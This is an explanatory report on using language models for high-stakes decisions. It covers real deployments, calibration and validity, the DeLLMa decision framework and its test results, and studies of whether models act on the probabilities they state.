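# Language models in high-stakes decisions: transparency, accuracy and the limits of controlled experiments

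## What does it mean to rely on a language model for a high-stakes decision?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its developers first train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions, and then train it further so that its answers are more helpful and more often right. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs.

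Investors, arbitrators and government departments now use language models in high-stakes decisions, where an error can seriously harm someone's health, money, liberty or opportunities. How far they should rely on the output depends on how accurate it is, whether anyone can see what produced it, and whether good test results carry over to real cases. Training does not guarantee any of these. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a model learns to generate plausible language, and that a fluent answer can still be false or contain a conclusion the evidence does not support.

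The prompt is the text given to the model. It may include an instruction, a question and many pages of case documents, and rewording it can change the answer. Many current models write a chain of thought before answering, which is reasoning text that may list options, do arithmetic or weigh evidence. This often improves the answer. The chain of thought reads like a person's working, but it is also generated text, and only experiments can show whether it describes what actually produced the answer. Researchers have also built fixed procedures around models, such as DeLLMa, which turns a goal, a list of options and some context into a recommended action.

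### Advising, recommending and deciding

An LLM advises when it supplies information and a person works out what to do. It recommends when it names an option that a person then accepts or rejects. It decides when its output takes effect without anyone's real approval. Four uses from 2025 and 2026 span the range:

- In finance, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, has since 2025 used LLMs to screen every company on its first day in the equity portfolio for links to problems such as forced labour, corruption or fraud, and staff review the findings before any investment decision.
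- In asylum cases, the UK Home Office uses an LLM to summarise interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims, a tool that became operational in April 2026, according to the responsible minister, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*.
- In law, AAA-ICDR (2025), the American Arbitration Association and its international division, opened an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone, with a human arbitrator authorising each outcome.
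- In public funding, US officials used ChatGPT to pick out humanities grants for cancellation in a cull of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, as Collins (2026), in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, reported.

ChatGPT's role in the grants case was formally advisory. But the federal judge, Colleen McMahon, found "not a scintilla of evidence" that staff had meaningfully reviewed whether its rationales made sense, the Miami Herald reported. When nobody checks a model's advice, the model is in effect making the decision. McMahon also rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for the classifications. This is one American court's ruling on a constitutional question, but it places responsibility where most people would expect it, on the deployer. The deployer is the organisation that uses a system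 and answers for the decisions, while the developer is the one that built it.

The asylum tool has a stronger safeguard against reliance, since officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. It is harder to establish whether a summary still affects how they read that evidence. In eleven interviews for the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), no official felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, though this is only their own impression.

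### Accuracy

Developers most often quote their system's agreement with a reference, meaning how often it picks the option that experts or an answer key mark as correct. Doctronic, whose AI chatbot renews existing prescriptions in a Utah pilot, found that its system's treatment plan matched the physicians' plan in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. Agreement is only as good as the reference, so a system that matches doctors closely will also repeat their mistakes. The test also differed from the pilot, because it called for treatment plans rather than renewals of drugs that a clinician has already prescribed.

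Accuracy can also mean calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen. Calibration matters because the right choice often depends on the size of a risk. A lender who earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $900 on a default breaks even at a 10% chance of default. A model that gives 5% where the true frequency is 15% leads the lender to make loans that lose money on average, even though it correctly predicts that each borrower will probably repay. Calibration alone is not enough, however. If 8% of all borrowers default, a model that outputs 8% for everybody is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish good borrowers from bad ones.

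Patients and borrowers care about whether using the system leaves people better off. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish this from accurate prediction, which can still lead to decisions that improve nothing, because the result also depends on how people and institutions respond. Trials in clinics can measure such benefits directly, but Utah could not yet do so when the state published an update about three months into its pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records no reports of serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit, since most outcome measures were due in later phases. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), doctors were still reviewing every refill order in July 2026, though the company expected to automate refills fully before long. The safety record up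 to then therefore covers only the chatbot's use with a doctor's review, and is weak evidence of how safe the chatbot would be alone.

### Transparency

An organisation can make its procedure visible, so that outsiders know the steps and where a person can intervene. The AI arbitrator's procedure is fairly visible. The parties check the system's understanding of their submissions, the system drafts a recommended award, and a human arbitrator reviews the analysis, revises it if necessary and issues the binding award (AAA-ICDR, 2025). However, a losing party can't learn from these steps why the draft favoured the other side.

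To do that, the party needs an account that names the factors that actually produced the output. Researchers call such an account faithful. An LLM can generate a plausible rationale for almost any decision, so the fact that it gives one is weak evidence that the rationale is true.

To reconstruct a decision, an outsider needs a record of the exact prompt, the documents, the model version and settings, the output, and any changes people made afterwards. The asylum pilots left a small gap in this record because the summaries did not cite the transcript passages they drew on. The designers left references out to keep the pilots technically simple, and some officials told the Home Office that they saved little time as a result, although the tool cut the review of a transcript by 23 minutes on average. References would also have helped with errors. Specialists checked every summary before its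 use in the pilots and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, but these checks would be expensive to keep up at full scale.

Even complete openness about a model's computation would not be enough to justify a decision based on it. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a hiring model built to show exactly which features lowered an applicant's score. This information does not establish that those features indicate a lack of integrity, or that the applicant should be rejected.

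### An invented case

Suppose a city housing office uses an LLM to decide applications for emergency rent aid. Before launch, the office runs the model on 200 old files, and it makes the same decision as the senior caseworkers in 184 of them (92%). The model also estimates each household's probability of losing its home within six months without aid. It gave 90% for each of fifty households that the office had refused, but only thirty of them (60%) lost their homes, so its probabilities are poorly calibrated. In the year after launch, as many applicants lose their homes as before, so agreement with the experts has brought no benefit. The caseworkers had always favoured people with complete paperwork, who tended to be able to manage without aid, and the model does the same.

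Its transparency is just as patchy. A chart on the office's website shows that the model reads the application, scores it against five published criteria, and grants or refuses it. The refusal letters always cite income and arrears. Yet an auditor who submits pairs of files that differ only in postcode gets different decisions, so the letters omit a factor that affects the outcome. The office keeps the letters but discards the prompts and the model version, so an applicant who appeals cannot reconstruct what happened. Better record-keeping would let the auditor rerun an old refusal exactly, but it would not explain why the postcode affected the decision or keep anyone housed.

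### The vocabulary of testing

The check on 200 files was a controlled experiment, a test in which the investigator fixes the cases, inputs, users or model version to attribute the result to the system. A randomised trial assigns people or sites by chance to work with or without the system. For example, the housing office could toss a coin for each new applicant to decide whether the model or a caseworker handles the file. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts such trials with benchmarks, which score a model's outputs against a fixed test set and do not measure how access to AI affects people's behaviour, performance or wellbeing. Deployment is use on real cases with real consequences, and in the housing office it begins when the first refusal letters go out.

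Validity concerns what can be concluded from a result. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. Mukundan and colleagues describe an employer who uses a model to predict how long people will stay in a job, and who treats a short predicted stay as a sign of low diligence. The prediction may be right, but people also leave because conditions are bad or another firm made a better offer. Internal validity is the extent to which a study shows that the named cause produced the result. It is weaker when people in the group without AI pick up the tool from colleagues, which shrinks the apparent effect. External validity is the extent to which the result holds for other people, cases, places and times. For instance, a finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next.

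Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. An otherwise flawless experiment with a badly chosen outcome measure gives "a credible answer to the wrong question" (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*).

Data leakage and distribution shift are two common reasons why test scores mislead. Data leakage means that the model has seen the test answers, or later information that reveals them, which makes its score too high from the start. If the housing office's old files still contained the caseworker's closing note, the model could score 92% by reading the note. Distribution shift means that the cases in use differ from the cases in the test, so a score that was accurate when the office measured it can stop being accurate. This could happen if the office tested the model on files from a year of stable rents and launched it just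 after the town's largest employer had closed.

### Confidence intervals and odds ratios

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that accounts for chance in which cases were sampled. The office found 92% agreement on its 200 files, but another 200 would have given a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 95%. The "95%" means that if many teams drew new samples and calculated intervals this way, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true rate. With only 50 files and the same 92%, the interval would run from about 81% to 97%. Doctronic's 99.2% on 500 cases gives an interval of roughly 98.0% to 99.7%, if the cases were sampled at random. These intervals account only for sampling chance, not for leaked answers, a poor reference or a change of task.

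If the interval for a difference between two groups includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect. A range from 2 points worse to 9 points better includes zero, but it is also compatible with mild harm or a sizeable benefit, so reporting it as proof that the system makes no difference would be a mistake.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose a second city runs the randomised trial, and after six months 40 of 100 households in the model's group have cleared their arrears, against 25 of 100 in the caseworkers' group. The odds are 40/60 (0.67) in the model's group and 25/75 (0.33) in the caseworkers' group. Dividing 0.67 by 0.33 gives an odds ratio of 2.0; a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

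40% is only 1.6 times 25%, so the odds ratio of 2 here does not mean "twice as likely", though people often read it that way. The error is small for rare events, where 4% against 2% gives an odds ratio of 2.04. It is much larger for common events, since a rise from 80% to 90% gives an odds ratio of 2.25 but increases the chance by only an eighth.

The second city's odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.7. A ratio of 1, which would mean no effect, lies just outside that interval, so the data fit poorly with no effect, but the true effect could be slight or very large. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about once in 40 trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter threshold of once in 200 for new claims about what AI causes, which this result would not meet. It also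 recommends wording that keeps a claim within the limits of the finding. For the second city, this would be roughly: among households applying there for rent aid, assignment to the model instead of a caseworker doubled the estimated odds of clearing arrears over six months (95% interval 1.1 to 3.7), and extending the claim to another city, model or kind of aid requires more evidence.

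## How does an LLM decision framework work, and what did its tests show?

An LLM decision framework asks a language model a series of small questions and uses an ordinary program to combine the answers into a recommendation. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) published one called *DeLLMa* (short for "Decision-making Large Language Model assistant"), along with its prompts, algorithms and costs. They designed it to choose better than a model that answers directly and to leave a record that a person can audit. The record lists forecasts and valuations separately, so someone who disagrees with a recommendation can in principle find the forecast or valuation that led to it.

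### Expected utility

DeLLMa follows the standard rule of decision theory, which is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. A state is one way in which the unknown parts of the world could turn out. Utility is a number for how good the result of an action would be in that state. Expected utility averages this number over all states, weighting each by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(s | C) × U(s, a)

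Here a is an action, s is a state, and C is the context supplied to the model. The sum runs over every state, and the recommended action is the one with the largest EU(a).

Suppose a farmer must choose between two crops. Crop A earns 100 in good weather and 20 in bad, while crop B earns 60 and 50. If the chance of good weather is 60%, A earns 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 on average and B earns 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 56, so A is better. At 40%, A earns 52 and B earns 54, so B is better. If p is the chance of good weather, the two crops earn the same on average when 20 + 80p = 50 + 10p, which gives p = 3/7, or about 43%. A is better above that point and B is better below it.

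A forecast error changes the decision only if the forecast and the true chance fall on opposite sides of that threshold. A farmer who believes the chance is 40% when it is actually 45% plants B and gives up 1.5 on average. If the true chance is 60%, the farmer still plants B but gives up 12 on average.

The earnings are only a stand-in for utility. If anything below 40 would bankrupt the farmer, crop B may be the sensible choice even at a 90% chance of good weather. A better weather forecast would not reveal this, so the framework needs to capture the farmer's preferences as well.

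### The four steps

One of the published problems has a Californian farmer choosing between apples and avocados for ten acres.

The model lists the unknown factors that could affect the result and a few plausible values for each. The apple and avocado problem has six factors: the climate, supply chain disruptions, and the changes in price and yield for each fruit. Each factor has three values, such as "increase", "no change" and "decrease". A state is one value for every factor, so there are 3⁶ = 729 states. With seven fruits there are 16 factors and about 43 million states, which is too many to go through, so the framework uses a sample.

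**Forecasting.** The model rates each value on a six-phrase scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". GPT-4 rated continued drought "very likely", a mild improvement "somewhat likely" and a significant improvement "unlikely". The program looks up a number for each phrase and rescales the numbers so that they add up to one. With invented weights of 6, 4 and 2, the three climates would get 50%, 33% and 17%. The program then multiplies across the k factors to get the probability of a whole state:

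p(s | C) = p₁(s₁ | C) × p₂(s₂ | C) × … × pₖ(sₖ | C)

This formula is correct only if the factors are independent, which Liu and colleagues assume to keep the computation simple. In farming they are not independent, because drought reduces yields and a poor harvest tends to raise prices. One state in a published prompt combines continued drought with rising yields for both fruits, and another combines a much better climate with falling yields for both. Such years can happen, but the formula gives them the same probability as if the weather had no effect on the harvest. It also exaggerates swings in revenue, because a higher price often makes up for a smaller crop.

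**Eliciting utilities.** The program draws states from the forecast, up to 64 in the main tests, and pairs each one with every action so that no action benefits from a lucky draw. It shuffles these pairs into batches of 32, and the model ranks each batch from best to worst. Neighbouring batches share some pairs, which links their rankings.

A ranking of 32 pairs contains 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 comparisons of one pair with another. The version called DeLLMa-Pairs uses all of them, while DeLLMa-Top1 uses only the 31 comparisons that involve the winner. The program then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the scores u that best account for a set of comparisons:

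P(i ranks above j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ))

Two pairs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of ranking higher, and a one-point lead raises the leading pair's chance to 73%. These scores are the utilities.

Rankings record the order of outcomes but not how much better one is than another, and this can change the decision. In the crop example, the four outcomes from best to worst are A in good weather, B in good weather, B in bad weather and A in bad weather. If the fitted scores were 3, 2, 1 and 0, crop A would need a 50% chance of good weather to be the better choice, instead of 43%. Raising A's good-weather earnings from 100 to 1,000 would not change the ranking. In practice a model's rankings are inconsistent, and it swaps close outcomes more often than distant ones, so the fit recovers some information about the size of the differences, though it is unclear how much.

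**Choosing.** For each action, the program averages the utilities over the n sampled states:

EU(a) ≈ (1/n) × Σ U(sᵢ, a)

The calculation no longer includes the probabilities because more likely states already appear more often in the sample. The program calculates the averages without the language model and recommends the action with the highest one.

### The tests

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 farm problems and 120 stock problems. In the farm problems, the model receives a summary of a US Department of Agriculture report from September 2021, plus that year's California prices and yields. The correct answer is the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year. In the stock problems, an investor with $10,000 buys one stock on December 1, 2023 and sells it on December 29. The model receives 24 months of past prices, and the correct answer is the stock with the highest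 return.

The researchers compared the framework with three simpler ways of prompting GPT-4: asking it directly, asking five times and taking the majority answer, and using a three-part chain of thought in which the model listed the unknowns, estimated their likelihood and then decided. DeLLMa-Pairs and DeLLMa-Top1 did better on average than all three in both settings.

At its best, GPT-4 with DeLLMa chose correctly in 73.3% of the farm problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. Without the framework, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 33.3% and 35.0%. DeLLMa cost $0.09 to $0.37 per problem, similar to o1-preview's $0.21. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them, so the results do not show whether a current model would benefit from the framework.

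Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers increased the sample from 4 to 64 states per action. But on a four-fruit problem, the largest setting used about 40 times as much text as a direct question.

The researchers also examined the two parts of the record that an auditor would read. For the forecasts, they looked up what happened to each farm factor and computed the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A perfect score is zero. GPT-4 scored 0.062, Gemini 1.5 scored 0.064 and Claude 3 scored 0.142. In a check reported in the appendix, the researchers replaced the real outcomes with randomly chosen ones, and GPT-4's forecasts scored 0.135 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 0.092. GPT-4's real score is better than that average by less than one standard deviation. A single farming year has too few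 outcomes to establish that the forecasts were well calibrated.

To test the utilities, people compared state-action pairs and the researchers counted how often GPT-4 ranked them the same way. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported 70.4% agreement in the preprint, where the authors were the only annotators. The final version added five outside volunteers, and agreement over 412 pairs was 68.4%. The annotators agreed with one another only 67.0% of the time, so GPT-4 matched people about as well as they matched each other, a respectable result given that random guessing would get about 50%. But the annotators were judging on behalf of an imaginary decision-maker, so the result does not show how well the framework captures a real user's preferences.

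### 120 problems from seven fruits

The 120 farm problems are much less varied than their number suggests. They cover every possible choice among two or more of the same seven fruits (2⁷ = 128 subsets, minus the empty set and the seven single fruits). All of them draw on one report and are scored against one year's results, so one correct ranking of the seven fruits would be enough to answer every problem.

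The best fruit is on 63 (2⁶ − 1) of the 120 menus and is the right answer on all of them. The second-best fruit is the right answer on another 31 (2⁵ − 1), so knowing the best two is enough to solve 94 problems, or 78%. A fixed ranking that is correct except for swapping the top two fruits fails on the 32 menus that contain both and gets the other 88 right. That is 73.3%, the same as DeLLMa's best score. The match is probably a coincidence, but it shows that a model can score this well without weighing the options afresh for each menu.

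The stock problems almost certainly share this structure. Liu and colleagues describe them only as 120 problems of varying sizes, built from seven candidates: AMD, Disney, GameStop, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SPY, a fund that tracks the US market. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reused both sets to test a rival framework and reported the results by number of options. Its percentages fit 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1 problems with two, three, four, five, six and seven options. These are the numbers of ways to choose that many candidates from seven.

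The table converts those percentages into numbers of correct answers. Chen and colleagues took their GPT-4 figures for DeLLMa from published results, and these figures are slightly lower than the best ones given above.

| Options | Problems | Menus that include the best option | Farm: GPT-4 asked directly | Farm: GPT-4 with DeLLMa-Pairs | Stocks: GPT-4 asked directly | Stocks: GPT-4 with DeLLMa-Pairs |
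|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 6 | 13 | 19 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 35 | 15 | 14 | 27 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | 35 | 20 | 6 | 21 | 5 | 22 |
| 5 | 21 | 15 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 13 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 120 | 63 | 33 | 84 | 33 | 74 |

Random guessing would get about 36 of the 120 right. When asked directly, GPT-4 did slightly worse than that in both settings, while o1-preview did slightly better, with 40 and 42 right. The simpler methods fell below chance on the larger menus, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the model was echoing the tone of the report. The same pattern would appear if the model always favoured the same wrong option, because a larger menu is more likely to contain both that option and a better one. Both explanations could be true. In one published example, GPT-4 chose grapefruit over apples because grapefruit had earned $11,117 an acre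 the previous year and apples had earned $4,636. Apples were the correct answer, and a model that reasons this way will make the same mistake on every menu that includes both fruits.

DeLLMa's results also suggest that it tends to favour particular options. On the stock problems, it did best on the largest menus, where a random guess is least likely to be right, as expected if it usually chose the stock that happened to win that month. On the farm problems, it got the seven-fruit menu and six of the seven six-fruit menus wrong, so it did not reliably favour the best fruit.

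The usual 95% confidence interval for 88 correct answers out of 120 is about 65% to 80%. That calculation assumes the problems are independent, but one swapped pair of fruits can change 32 answers at once. The real uncertainty is much larger because the test covers only one farming year and one month of share prices. Testing the seven-fruit menu in twenty different years would be more informative than testing all 120 menus from 2022.

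### Were the farm answers in the training data?

Data leakage could have raised the farm scores. Liu and colleagues guarded against it in the stock problems by choosing a month too recent to be in the training data for their version of GPT-4. They describe no such precaution for the farm problems, whose answers date from 2022. OpenAI said that model's training data ended in April 2023, so the data probably included news about the 2022 harvest, even if some of the official statistics came out later.

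However, simple recall can't explain DeLLMa's lead. GPT-4 had the same training when the researchers asked it directly, and it got only 27.5% of the farm problems right. Detailed questions about each fruit's price and yield may bring out information that a direct question does not, and the published results do not rule this out.

### Did the forecasts drive the choice?

To see how much the forecasts mattered, Liu and colleagues replaced them with uniform ones, which give every value of a factor the same probability. They ran this test on the farm problems with 16 sampled states per fruit, a setting that takes less compute. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 58.3%, or two fewer correct answers out of 120. Gemini 1.5 also got two fewer right, while Claude 3 got ten fewer, falling from 40.8% to 32.5%.

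With GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, the framework still beat plain prompting when the forecasts were poor, when a factor was missing and when irrelevant factors were added. Liu and colleagues interpret this as robustness. The results are reassuring for a user who worries about bad forecasts.

This is less reassuring for an auditor, because if removing the forecasts hardly changes the decisions, the drought and price probabilities the auditor checks had little effect on them. More broadly, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports that models often act only partly on the probabilities they state.

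The forecasts' negative log-likelihood, which was also published, helps to explain the result. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a forecast gave to the value that came true, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored 1.11, Gemini 1.5 scored 1.09 and Claude 3 scored 1.20. A uniform forecast over three values scores −ln(1/3), or 1.10. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, and three values per factor, as in the farm prompt, then GPT-4's forecasts were about as informative as a uniform forecast, and replacing them could not make its decisions much worse. This does not explain why Claude 3's decisions worsened most without its forecasts, which scored worse than uniform.

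With GPT-4, then, the ranking step must have contributed most to the results, and it departs from the theory in one respect. Utility should measure how good an outcome would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. But the ranking prompt repeats the verbal forecasts, and GPT-4 used them. In the apple and grapefruit problem, it justified its top-ranked pair partly by saying that continued drought was "very likely". Probability therefore affects the decision twice, in the sampling and in the ranking. The forecasts could still have had some influence on the uniform test if the researchers left them in the ranking prompt, but it is unclear from the description of the test whether they did.

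The same example shows how an audit can expose faulty reasoning. GPT-4's top-ranked pair combined planting apples with an imagined year in which the price of apples rose and their yield stayed the same. In that year, grapefruit's price and yield both rose, and grapefruit had started from 2.4 times apples' revenue per acre. Apples were the correct answer for 2022, but this argument gives no good reason to plant them. Anyone who reads the record can find this problem, which a recommendation alone would have hidden.

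### Retests

Chen and colleagues also ran DeLLMa on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. DeLLMa-Pairs got 27.5% of the farm problems and 34.2% of the stock problems right, compared with 70.0% and 61.7% in the published GPT-4 results. GPT-4o got 50.8% of the farm problems right when asked directly, so on these figures the framework made it much less accurate on them.

These results warrant some caution, because Chen and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and their tables do not always match. One gives GPT-4o with a chain of thought 56.7% on the farm problems, and another gives it 31.7%. Even so, large swings are unsurprising in a test with seven fruits and one year, because a model that ranks a different fruit first can gain or lose dozens of problems. The stock scores also seem a poor measure of investing skill, since Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, got 60.0% of the problems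 right with no framework, while GPT-4o got 26.7%.

Chen and colleagues' framework, DecisionFlow, has the model build a table of options and attributes, weight the attributes, discard the minor ones and add up the scores. With GPT-4o it reached 76.7% on the farm problems and 64.7% on the stock problems. The farm result depends heavily on how many factors the framework keeps for each fruit. Keeping the three most important gave 76.7%, keeping two gave 52.5%, and keeping all of them gave 59.2%. Because these settings were compared on the same 120 problems, the best figure is probably too high.

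*PlanU* (2025) tested DeLLMa on a block-stacking puzzle in which moves have uncertain results. With Mistral-7B, another small model, DeLLMa did better than a chain of thought on two-step puzzles but got much worse as the number of steps grew. This fits its design, which handles a single choice from a short list, a limit that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that using the prototype without further safeguards could cause significant financial losses, and they expect users to run extensive field tests first or combine it with an analyst's judgement.

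None of these retests used a model from 2026. A fair test of one would need new problems, because the 2022 harvest and December 2023 share prices have been public for years and are probably in current models' training data.

### Successors

One later framework, *LAMDA*, published in *Decision Analysis* in 2026, drops DeLLMa's assumption that all factors are independent. It uses a language model to turn a written description into an influence diagram. This chart maps the decision, the uncertain events and the values at stake, with arrows showing which depend on which. In a farm diagram, one arrow could run from drought to yield and another from yield to price. The workflow checks the model's output for faults and has the model regenerate the parts that fail.

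The LAMDA researchers built their own set of typical decision problems, on which the framework made better decisions than models working alone or with a chain of thought. They also applied it to disease-control experts' discussions of a hypothetical pandemic. This is closer to a real high-stakes decision than choosing from seven fruits. It shows that the method can organise such a discussion, but does not show that the resulting decisions would be right. The researchers present the diagrams as drafts for people to review and refine.

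*UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) also starts from an influence diagram. The model estimates each component of the expected utility separately, and a formula combines them by addition and multiplication. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) instead describes training small models to follow a coherent decision procedure themselves, without an outer framework.

DeLLMa's utilities come from the language model's estimate of what the user would want, so it could miss that the farmer cannot afford a bad year. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks the user instead. It chooses the questions that should narrow down the person's preferences most, such as which of two investment portfolios they would rather hold. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the user's comparisons rather than a language model's. The user can also set firm rules,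 and the system excludes any option that breaks them. In tests on investment choices, it made better recommendations than language models alone after the first few questions, though mixing several types of question made its later recommendations less stable. The investors in these tests were simulated, and real people may answer less consistently.

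## Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Suppose a hospital's language model gives a patient a 4% chance of having a heart attack and recommends sending the patient home. An auditor can check the 4% against what happened to similar patients, but this reveals little about the recommendation if the model would also have sent the patient home at 40%. DeLLMa computes the choice outside the model. A deployer who instead asks the model for a decision can't assume that the decision follows from the stated probability.

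A model has belief-action consistency if its choices follow from the probabilities it states and the penalties given in its prompt. In experiments from 2026, strong models came fairly close to this when they chose between two actions, such as referring a patient or not. Small models often made choices that didn't match their stated probabilities, and even some fairly strong models failed when the right choice was to decline to answer.

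### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care. Referring a patient who does not need it is a false alarm, which costs F. Failing to refer a patient who does need it is a miss, which costs M. Referring costs (1 − p) × F on average, and not referring costs p × M. Referring is therefore the better choice when

(1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M)

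The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%, and if a false alarm is ten times as bad, it is about 91%. The same rule gives the lender's break-even point in the earlier example, 100 / (100 + 900) = 10%.

The rule also applies to whether a model should answer a question. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses 9 and declining scores 0. A model that is 70% sure would score 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 on average by answering, so it should decline. It should answer only if it is more than 90% sure, or more than 99% sure if a wrong answer loses 100.

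A model can break the rule by choosing an action on the wrong side of the threshold. It can also change the probability it states when the prompt mentions the stakes, even if the evidence is the same.

### Declining to answer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models exam-style questions and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100. The models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, so the failure was in how they decided whether to answer. Telling them to use their confidence in that decision made almost no difference.

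The hardest questions came from HLE, a benchmark of expert-level problems. With penalties of 10 or more, the ten models' choices on HLE matched the threshold rule in only 12% to 62% of cases. When the researchers applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence, all ten scores improved but stayed below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. The models were far too confident. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, was 91% sure on average, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points.

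Overconfidence can make a model look consistent, because a model that answers nearly everything matches the rule whenever it states a high enough confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the rule most often, in 62% of cases. GPT-5-nano matched it in only 19%, but its average stated confidence was lower, at 51%. When the researchers used the rule to decide for GPT-5-nano, it had the best score of the ten models, just below zero.

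Models may answer so often partly because developers reward it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess on a hard exam. If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, guessing can only help. The paper argues that training and testing have taught models to guess in the same way.

However, a model that declines often may not be following the threshold it was given. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models, with prompts that told them to decline if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one point, when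 it should have increased it. Without the line, one model declined about 40% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed confidence.

There is also evidence that confidence affects whether models decline to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o and three open models on 1,000 four-option factual questions. They first measured each model's confidence, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. Low confidence predicted declining much better than the other factors they examined, such as the topic of the question. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, boosting the internal activity associated with confidence made the model decline less, and suppressing it made the model decline more.

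These models also declined more often when the researchers raised the threshold in the prompt, but they did not apply it accurately. Moon notes that GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a well-calibrated model would have answered nearly all of them.

The prompt may explain part of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to pick an answer, rate their confidence and compare it with a threshold, whereas a model given only a penalty has to work out the threshold itself. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) proposes splitting the task into separate skills, and models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected value in separate steps.

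### Choosing between two actions

The results for emergency triage are more favourable. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used 1,248 versions of patient descriptions written by clinicians. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. In the second query, they explained in ordinary words how bad a miss was relative to a false alarm, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. They then calculated which ratio best accounted for the model's choices.

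GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and two DeepSeek V4 models followed them when they reasoned first, but hardly responded to them when they didn't. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction at every reasoning level, but by less than the prompt specified, especially at the extremes.

A consistent model should also make the same choice when the same costs appear in different words. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They put 16 prompts to nine models about every case. Some of the prompts were equivalent instructions, such as:

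- act if the probability is above one third;
- treat a miss as twice as costly as a false alarm;
- accept a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it does not.

The researchers showed the thresholds that three of the models actually used. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, followed the instructions most closely, and the wording of the prompt largely didn't affect it. The weaker Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B used different thresholds for different wordings, and models often needed a higher probability to act if the prompt called the action a bet. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be a form of risk aversion, but a deployer's choice of words can still change who gets screened.

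They also inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. This worked well for the most capable models, where one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of responses. The probability an auditor sees is therefore quite informative about these models' decisions.

However, it matters when the auditor asks for the probability. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several chains of thought about the same case and state a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from which chain of thought the model had written. A probability from a new session may therefore differ from the one that was relevant to the original decision, so a deployer who wants a useful record should save the probability from the original session.

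### Small models and training

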